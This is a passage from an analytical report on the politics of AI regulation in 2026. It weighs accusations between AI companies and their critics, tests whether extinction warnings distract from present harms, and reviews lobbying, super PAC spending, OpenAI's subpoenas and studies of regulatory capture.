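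### Which accusations can anyone check?

An accusation is worth investigating if it could turn out to be wrong. The table lists evidence that would count against some of the claims about AI companies and their critics.

| Accusation | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Safety rules hand victory to China | American developers keep their lead after the rules take effect |
| State AI laws damage startups | New AI companies do as well in California as in states without such laws |
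| Anthropic could switch off Claude in battle | Proof that it has no access to deployed models, which it gave in court |
| Anthropic wants to regulate open models out of existence | Its support for a law that leaves developers free to publish them |
| Anthropic favours rule by AI | Outside checks showing that it trains Claude to accept human control |
| Anthropic's safety reputation is only branding | An independent comparison that finds it safer than its rivals |
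| The critic is a luddite Antichrist, a "woke" company or part of an "industrial complex" | None |

The disputants use the labels in the last row to tell an audience whom to dislike. No evidence can disprove these labels, because the disputants can always explain a good deed by the accused as part of the plot.

Many accusations combine an insult with a testable claim, and the two are worth separating before rejecting either. Hegseth's accusation of "arrogance and betrayal" raised a real question about whether an army should depend on a supplier that sets conditions, and Thiel's talk of the Antichrist raised one about who would enforce a worldwide ban.

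Every camp accuses the other side of wanting to concentrate power. Thiel and Petti accuse safety advocates, Sacks and the Center for AI Safety accuse Anthropic, and Amodei accuses governments that might use AI for tyranny. Readers can check the charge against the text of a proposal by asking who could block a model, who could overrule that decision, and who could build the next one.

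## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Some critics of the AI industry focus mainly on what its leaders leave out. Rules on biased hiring software, copyright, working conditions or children's use of chatbots would cost AI companies money now, while a rule about superintelligence may cost them little until somebody builds it. On this view, companies gain whenever lawmakers spend their time on a hypothetical catastrophe instead. An article in Undark, a science magazine, argued that warning of such a threat takes "far less sacrifice" than dealing with the harms AI already does.

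The best-known version of the charge came in March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype". The four researchers had worked together on a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. They wrote that the letter ignored harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission, spreading large amounts of synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make developers disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products produce.

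They overstated what the letter left out, since they also praised its request for watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, worked at Hugging Face, which promotes open models, and disclosure rules suit such a company better than they suit OpenAI. Their complaint about who takes part in the debate is stronger, because gig workers, artists and the people who filter disturbing outputs already live with AI's effects but have far less say than executives do.

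Timnit Gebru repeated the charge in October 2026, in an interview summarised in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their systems as "superpowerful" and lobby for "self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. Her account partly fits the industry-funded testing body that Hassabis proposed and the others praised, but not the government veto that Anthropic requested in June.

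Critics can also help the companies by accident. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype about a technology and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that emotion-recognition software would let governments spot dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. His warning relied on the sellers' claims, and a rule based on that warning would not help a job applicant whom the software misjudged.

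The charge that talk of extinction is a distraction combines three claims that need different evidence: that such talk makes the public care less about present harms, that it makes lawmakers neglect them, and that companies encourage it because it has these effects.

### Do warnings sell AI?

Some critics also say that the warnings work as advertising. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

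Investment in AI and fear of it did rise together. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites $25.2 billion in generative AI funding, nearly eight times the 2022 level. But it points out that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both, because it impressed investors and frightened people. It adds that many of the dangers people warn about, such as biological weapons, don't require an all-powerful machine. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer too.

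The warnings seem to have failed as advertising to the general public. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports a survey of about 2,300 people in which 64% thought advanced AI would probably threaten humanity's survival one day and 80% expected extensive job losses within ten years. The pollster, Blue Rose Research, is aligned with the Democrats, and a technology think tank has accused it of asking leading questions about AI. The survey chart is dated 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, so it can't show the effect of Amodei's essay.

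Claims that frighten voters may still attract investors and corporate customers. A good test would be whether orders or investment rise after a warning that comes without a new model. A rise would not show that the warning was false. Samrat X and Sharma argue in *The men building AI want us to fear it* (2026) that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and AI may still be able to kill everyone.

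### The public's attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would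 be.

The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. The last column is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
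| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, their ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only one rating fell, by less than half a point out of ten, and it didn't fall in the larger Study 3. The clearest effect on these ratings was an increase in Study 1, where people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

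In Study 3, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took extinction literally. Perhaps many didn't, or perhaps a ten-point scale can't show how much worse extinction would be.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, overstates the study's findings in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. The researchers also chose what each group read, so the study can't show whether extinction stories take front-page space from stories about bias. Emma Hoes said more carefully in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense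 of present problems.

### Lawmakers' attention

People answering a survey can rate two dangers as serious, but a committee that discusses superintelligence has less time to discuss hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the effects of extinction talk on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

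US state bills and laws give some evidence on this question. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) sorted bills by subject, and MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted those that became law. Babwah Brennen of New York University continued the count in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

| Source and period | Present harms | Catastrophic risks |
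|---|---|---|
| Future of Privacy Forum, bills in 2025 | 11.7% on high-risk automated decisions, 9.6% on employment, 8.8% on health | 2.9% on frontier or foundation models, 5.4% on "AI safety" |
| MultiState, 136 laws by 21 November 2025 | 65 on deepfakes | 1, California's SB 53 |
| Babwah Brennen, 109 laws by 1 July 2026 | 14 on companion chatbots, at least 6 on health insurers | A whistleblower law in Connecticut |

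New York added its RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with a third frontier law in 2026. Far more legislation still addresses present harms. The same is true in Congress. *From Proposal to Passage*, the Future of Privacy Forum's list of AI laws from 2023 to 2025 that affect private companies, includes only one federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent.

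But counting laws overstates the burden on AI companies. Of MultiState's 136 laws, 110 imposed no duties on private developers or on businesses that use AI. Many punish people who misuse it, such as the makers of sexual deepfakes. A critic could fairly reply that legislators have addressed present harms without burdening AI companies much. The number of bills is also a poor measure of how long lawmakers debated each one, and Babwah Brennen writes that frontier models have been at the forefront of policy debates for years, even though so few laws have resulted.

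The critics' best example of a neglected present harm is algorithmic bias. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but no other state passed a similar law in 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed the bill that came closest. Colorado severely cut back its law in 2026. Babwah Brennen calls this the "near total collapse" of such protections.

Fear of extinction is an unlikely cause, though, because states turned mainly to other present problems, such as children's use of chatbots and the cost of data centres. President Trump's order of December 2025 listed child safety and data centres among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states, which Babwah Brennen thinks may have influenced the states' choices. Optimism may distract legislators more than fear does. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state AI committees, found that they discussed risks such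 as privacy and job losses in far less depth than AI's benefits.

California enacted a major law on present harms while extinction was in the headlines. On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's resignation, Governor Newsom signed 13 laws to protect children online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of them, SB 1119, limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The legislature had also passed bills on automated firing and on bias in medical software. It had done most of this work before the September alarm, so the timing shows only that the alarm didn't stop bills that were nearly finished.

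Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics, because it focused on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, much as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. The House of Lords said that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

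### The companies' intention

An internal document recommending talk of extinction as a way to avoid other rules would settle whether companies intend to distract from present harms. Without one, their lobbying is the best evidence. Companies that wanted a distraction should support laws on catastrophe and oppose laws on present harms. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to SB 1047, which was about catastrophe, and in 2026 OpenAI supported SB 1119, which is about present harms. OpenAI had strong reasons to support it, since the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide after receiving advice from ChatGPT. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois frontier law. OpenAI's record fits a preference for mild or unavoidable rules better than a plan to distract.

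Some executives have used the distraction argument themselves. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta had an interest in keeping attention on current problems, because rules for frontier models threatened its open-weight models. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued in part that the bill overlooked the risks of smaller, specialised models. Concern about other harms can therefore help the largest developers avoid a law aimed at catastrophic risks.

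Developers have addressed some present harms. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched technical documents from 2022 to 2025 on seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude. Developers had discussed discrimination and hate speech from the beginning, and paid more attention to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction in the last two years. They said very little about people becoming addicted to chatbots or losing skills by relying on them.

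A keyword search can't show whether a company fixed the problems it mentioned, but the pattern suggests a simpler explanation than deliberate distraction. Fewer insults and errors make a chatbot easier to sell, while reducing addiction means persuading customers to use it less. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no economic incentive for companies to do that, so they want regulation. Companies would have the same reason to neglect addiction even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

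### Shared remedies and real trade-offs

The same rules can often reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction. SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A state that has built such a system could extend it to discrimination or harm to children. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028, and SB 1119 requires risk assessments and independent child-safety audits of chatbots, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Another California law, AB 316, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, which could help victims of biased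 decisions and of runaway agents.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the present harms of AI can worsen other existential risks. For example, a flood of false information could make a pandemic harder to control. People who take extinction seriously can also be hostile to AI companies. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and regulate aggressively.

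Preventing extinction and reducing present harms compete when they need different work from the same people. Swoboda and colleagues accept that cleaning biased material out of training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. An expert in biological weapons can't easily audit hiring software, and there are already too few evaluators. The two concerns can also call for regulating different models. A computing threshold like SB 53's covers the most powerful models but misses a small one that unfairly rejects job applicants.

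Federal pre-emption could turn this competition into a direct trade. If the September Senate draft's override of state laws were broad enough to cover employment, insurance and chatbots, people would lose existing protections in exchange for protection against a catastrophe. Anthropic's narrower proposal would largely avoid this.

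## How do company interests reach lawmakers, and what have studies measured?

Any company with a stake in pre-emption can pay lobbyists to talk to the senators drafting it, and its executives can spend money to help elect the next Congress. American law requires public reports on both kinds of spending, so the sums are the best-documented part of industry influence, but the reports show little about what the money achieved.

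### Federal lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government from July to September 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that this was 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

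Older technology companies still spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company. According to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending in the first half of the year and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years.

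| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million | digi.no |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million | digi.no |
| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million | digi.no |
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million | digi.no |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | Gold |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September | About $7.5 million | POGO |

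Counts of lobbying spending don't always agree. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter, and that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia. POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in that quarter, which would leave $2.9 million for Nvidia, more than Anthropic is likely to have spent. Double counting is a common cause of such gaps, because a company's own report includes its payments to outside lobbying firms, and those firms file reports too.

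These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $5 million an hour, so half a year of lobbying cost it about 40 minutes' revenue. The federal figures exclude advertising, research grants and lobbying of state legislatures. Trade associations also lobby on companies' behalf. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted about $20 million in lobbying by 11 technology companies and their associations in the first quarter. But Meta and Google also lobby about competition law, taxes and children's use of social media, so their totals aren't all spending on AI rules.

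Anthropic publicly asks for stricter rules than OpenAI does, and it spent more on lobbying in the first half of the year. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was therefore wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". POGO notes that the companies' positions vary. Still, a company can support a law in public and try to weaken it in private, and Wei and colleagues cite reporting that many do. Lobbying reports can't show whether a company did this, because they list the bills that lobbyists discussed but not the changes they asked for.

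### Two super PAC networks

Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones, has attracted over $140 million since it started in August 2025. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2026, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, also contributed.

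Brockman spent his own money, but he has described his political spending as serving OpenAI's mission. OpenAI's Chris Lehane advised him on the spending and held talks with Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs before the network began.

Leading the Future's founders copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a super PAC called Fairshake, which Lehane helped launch, spent tens of millions of dollars attacking candidates who wanted strict rules for cryptocurrency and supporting friendly candidates from both parties. One of Leading the Future's two directors was formerly Fairshake's chief spokesman, and the network likewise has separate arms for Republican and Democratic races.

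Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First later in 2025 to oppose it. Their network supports transparency rules and chip export controls and opposes pre-emption of state laws, positions close to Anthropic's. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports a second $20 million in late July.

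*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic says Public First may not spend the company's gifts on elections. It also reports a separate $1 million from Amodei himself. The condition restricts the network less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the staff and policy advertising, Public First can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Anthropic and Brockman were both paying for politics that suited company interests, and the same suspicion applies to each. Anthropic did announce its gift, although a non-profit like Public First Action can usually keep its donors secret.

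Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, their executives and investors have given more than $180 million in total to the two sides' super PACs and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. The centre campaigns for stricter rules on political money. In May 2026 it complained to the Federal Election Commission that super PACs in the Leading the Future network were hiding who received their payments. *The Intercept* later found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Voters could not find out who had made an advertisement, although they could find out who had paid for it.

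In June 2026 the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that often criticises OpenAI, linked a set of fake social media accounts to Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future. One account, "@JonathanDoomer", posed as an opponent of AI and posted memes promoting violence to stop the technology. Build American AI did not deny the link in its reply, saying that the accounts were not a central part of its strategy. The account was likely to give people who saw it a worse opinion of real safety advocates, some of whom were asking for little more than published safety plans.

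### Alex Bores's campaign in New York

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and co-author of the state's RAISE Act. He was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, where Democrats nearly always win in November.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, a House candidate. Campaign filings suggest that Public First's groups spent about $13.2 million supporting him, though Stan puts the figure at about $15 million. On the lower figure, the two networks spent about $21.3 million for or against him, or 42% of the $50.7 million that Sledge reports they spent on all their primaries.

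The network's advertisements had little to do with AI policy. They criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use, even though a co-founder of Palantir was one of the network's donors. Immigration enforcement was probably a better issue for turning Democratic voters against him than his work regulating AI companies. Voters could not tell from the advertisements why the donors wanted him to lose.

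Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, so the side that spent more on him lost. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. He had the support of Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman, and might have won without any help from the AI industry. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. Having lost, he has some reason to see it that way, but the attacks did bring national attention to a primary that few people outside New York would otherwise have followed.

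Leading the Future may have been trying to influence other politicians anyway. A state legislator who saw donors spend $8 million against a colleague might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. That would be a success for the donors, but it would leave almost no evidence, because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

### The November 2026 elections

After the primaries, both networks became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

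The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that opposition to data centres helped to shape important races as Democrats won control of Congress. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

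Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, including Public First's own, so a bad year for Republicans explains much of the pattern in the results. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had also lost its most expensive race in June.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side favoured by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This result reflects cryptocurrency spending more than AI spending. Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the combined total, including $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio, while AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats.

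Win rates can also overstate a group's success. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* that Fairshake backed the winner in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's preference for safe seats would inflate its win rate in the same way.

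Donors can still benefit from backing a candidate who is certain to win, because the winner will vote on AI bills and may remember who helped. Both AI networks supported Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican, with $473,000 from Leading the Future and $808,000 from Public First. They disagree about nearly everything in AI policy, so at least one was probably seeking his goodwill more than rewarding his views. Election results can't show whether either will get that goodwill.

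### OpenAI's coalition for children

Companies can also seek influence through groups that legislators trust more than they trust companies. OpenAI tried this with child safety in California.

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill to protect children from harmful chatbots. Common Sense Media, the non-profit that had sponsored the bill, then proposed a ballot measure with similar rules. OpenAI filed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two organisations agreed on a joint one. Several advocacy groups objected that the compromise would protect AI companies from liability and weaken age checks. By February the two organisations had suspended the joint measure and turned to the legislature.

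They created the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition to support those negotiations. OpenAI pledged $10 million and was the coalition's only funder as of April. *The San Francisco Standard* reported that some of the children's groups invited to endorse the coalition's priorities had not known how deeply OpenAI was involved. At least two withdrew after finding out.

The newspaper described the priorities as "vague but fairly uncontroversial", so the groups may have lost nothing by endorsing them. But a legislator who sees a list of children's charities under a proposal will reasonably take the list as evidence that people with no money at stake agree with it. In Yandle's terms, OpenAI was a bootlegger recruiting Baptists, and it didn't tell all of them who was paying. OpenAI later supported SB 1119, California's chatbot law. That law could be a success for the coalition, for the groups that distrusted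 the coalition, or for neither, since the legislature had been trying to pass such a law before OpenAI got involved.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a non-profit with a handful of staff that was sponsoring SB 53. He said OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. NBC News later found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it.

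OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its court case with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from restructuring. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said several organisations had begun to oppose the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief in the case. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk, by then a competitor, was funding or coordinating the criticism. Encode said Musk was not funding it.

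It was fair to ask about funding, because Musk had a large commercial interest in stopping OpenAI and had given money years earlier to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena. Concern about funding does less to explain the request for Calvin's correspondence about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

A subpoena can do harm whatever the sender intended. OpenAI could easily afford its lawyers, while a group with two or three employees has to stop its work to find one. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover his group because of the subpoena. OpenAI's critics still spoke out and publicised the subpoenas widely, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

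### Seventeen interviews about influence

Early in 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with experts from government, universities and non-profits about how industry affects American AI policy. They showed each expert a list of ways companies might influence policy. Money for elections was not the experts' main worry.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies use agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers think about before they decide anything. Direct lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in 9. Only four experts named donations and gifts as an important channel at the time. Another correctly predicted that they would become one.

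Interviewees described how companies set the agenda. Companies tell officials that regulating AI would mean losing an arms race with China. They hold workshops on which risks matter most, and they steer attention toward chatbots' text and images and away from police or military uses. One expert said companies like to argue about technical details because they have the most data and other groups then drop out of the discussion.

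Developers' voluntary promises can also shape legislation. In 2024, some experts worried that documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would become the starting point for laws. This happened the following year with SB 53, though it may not have been a bad thing, since legislators who wanted safety plans had few other working examples to copy.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One argued that developers' products weren't yet commercially successful, so they had no market to protect. That was reasonable in early 2024, but it no longer applies to Anthropic. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. These answers don't support Sacks's theory that the main danger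 is a leading developer asking for too much regulation.

Most interviewees also did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. Very little such policy existed at the time, and the experts named 14 different goals by which to judge it.

Wei and colleagues counted opinions from 17 interviews, which can't show how common a practice is. Showing interviewees a list probably made them mention more of the items on it. The researchers invited people with varied political views but contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so company staff could not give their side. The study also has a connection to the safety movement, one camp in the dispute. RAND, the research institute whose ethics committee approved the study, has received large grants for AI work from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds much of that movement. The finding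 that experts fear weak rules suits the movement, although experts focused on present harms said much the same.

The interviews are also dated. None of the experts thought then that companies were using private threats to influence AI policy, but experts asked after OpenAI's subpoenas might well answer differently. Direct evidence from the period is thin too. For instance, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, and Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The aide may have arranged that, or Schumer may have wanted to hear from a very large company.

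### A hundred news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "capture mechanisms" in five categories, ranging from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do. The researchers then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection of articles about influence over regulation that a group of experts had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final talks on the EU AI Act. To choose these, the researchers began with 24,629 search results, kept only those from Reuters, filtered the headlines for words such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" and "rule", and sampled what remained.

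Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common category was what the researchers call "elusion of law", such as breaking privacy or copyright law or interpreting it in a self-serving way. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. But the results depend heavily on the choice of articles.

| Share of articles that mention it | The experts' collection (25) | Reuters (75) |
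|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% |

Lobbying was 13 times as common in the articles experts had collected about influence as in the Reuters news reports. The difference came from how the articles were selected, not from how much companies lobbied in the weeks covered. Filtering headlines for "antitrust" would similarly bring in more stories about companies accused of breaking the law.

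Two people read each article separately. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35. They then discussed every difference and dropped the instances they couldn't agree on. This is a respectable method, but another pair of readers might well have reached a total other than 249.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they say the findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a private meeting or a copyright violation is not capture unless it leads to a policy that harms the public. Birhane and colleagues marked 64 of the 75 Reuters articles as containing a mechanism of capture, but did not establish that any of them involved such a policy.

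Another limitation is that all 11 justifications the researchers identified are arguments for fewer, later or softer rules. A company that exaggerated a danger to burden its rivals could appear under "lobbying" or "hyping technologies", but the study can't separate that case from the rest. It therefore can't show whether Sacks's kind of capture is rarer than the kind its authors fear.

The researchers disclose that their lab at Trinity College Dublin has grants from the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, Luminate, the European AI & Society Fund and the Bestseller Foundation, some of which pay for campaigns for stricter control of technology companies. They are also open about wanting to resist corporate influence. None of this shows that they marked an article wrongly, and they made their work easier to criticise by reporting disagreements.

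Hanna Barakat's 2024 study of *The New York Times*'s reporting on AI bears more directly on agenda-setting. She found that 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. The study measured whom the newspaper quoted, but not whether its coverage changed lawmakers' minds.

### Safety methods as a way round the law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use technical safeguards to influence the law, either by moving an activity outside existing rules or by persuading regulators to rely on the industry's own standards.

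One of their examples of the first is federated learning, in which a company sends a model to people's phones, trains it there, and collects only the resulting changes to the model. This protects privacy somewhat, because the company never gathers the raw data. But if a law's duties begin when a company collects personal data, the company may argue that those duties don't apply, even though it has learned from what people typed. Synthetic data, which a model generates to resemble real records, can raise the same problem.

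A developer that invents the standard safety test for a dangerous ability has a good deal of influence over what counts as safe. Regulators without their own experts may adopt the test, which the developer will already have passed.

Yew and Judge make a legal and conceptual argument from chosen examples, so their work can't show how often this happens. They also don't need to assume bad intentions. An engineer may develop a privacy method because she cares about privacy, and the company's lawyers may later find another use for it. The idea is most useful for asking whether a particular safeguard alone would protect the public better than the rule it replaces, as it sometimes will.

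### Has influence changed any law?

None of these studies shows that industry influence changed an outcome. To show that, a researcher would need to know what lawmakers would have done if the companies had not tried to influence them. Comparing spending with results doesn't help much, because companies lobby hardest when they expect a bill that would hurt them. Lobbying and regulation could increase in the same year even if the lobbying weakened every law.

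Political scientists have used better methods to study influence on lawmakers outside AI. In 2016 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. The members were all political donors, but the group told only a randomly chosen set of offices. Those offices were three to four times as likely as the others to provide a senior official. So donations can buy access, at least for people who ask for a meeting, though the experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

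Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy disputes in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). The richer side won only slightly more often than the poorer one, while the side defending existing policy had a large advantage. The United States has few binding federal rules on frontier AI, so this advantage helps companies that oppose such rules, but it works against companies that want Congress to override state laws, because that would also require a new law.

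The record on pre-emption fits that finding. The Senate rejected the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws even though several large companies wanted relief from them. Lobbying may have contributed to President Trump's order against those laws that December, but Trump and Sacks already opposed them, and nobody has published evidence that separates the companies' influence from the administration's own views.

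Influence is easier to trace in the wording of a bill, where a researcher can compare a company's letter with the next draft. California's SB 1047 is the best-documented American example, because its author, Scott Wiener, publicly said that the August 2024 amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry. A developer had therefore changed the text of a safety bill in a way that made compliance cheaper. The changes might have harmed the public, but they might also have made the law more workable. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so their effects could not be observed.

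## How far should a warning be discounted because the speaker has an interest?

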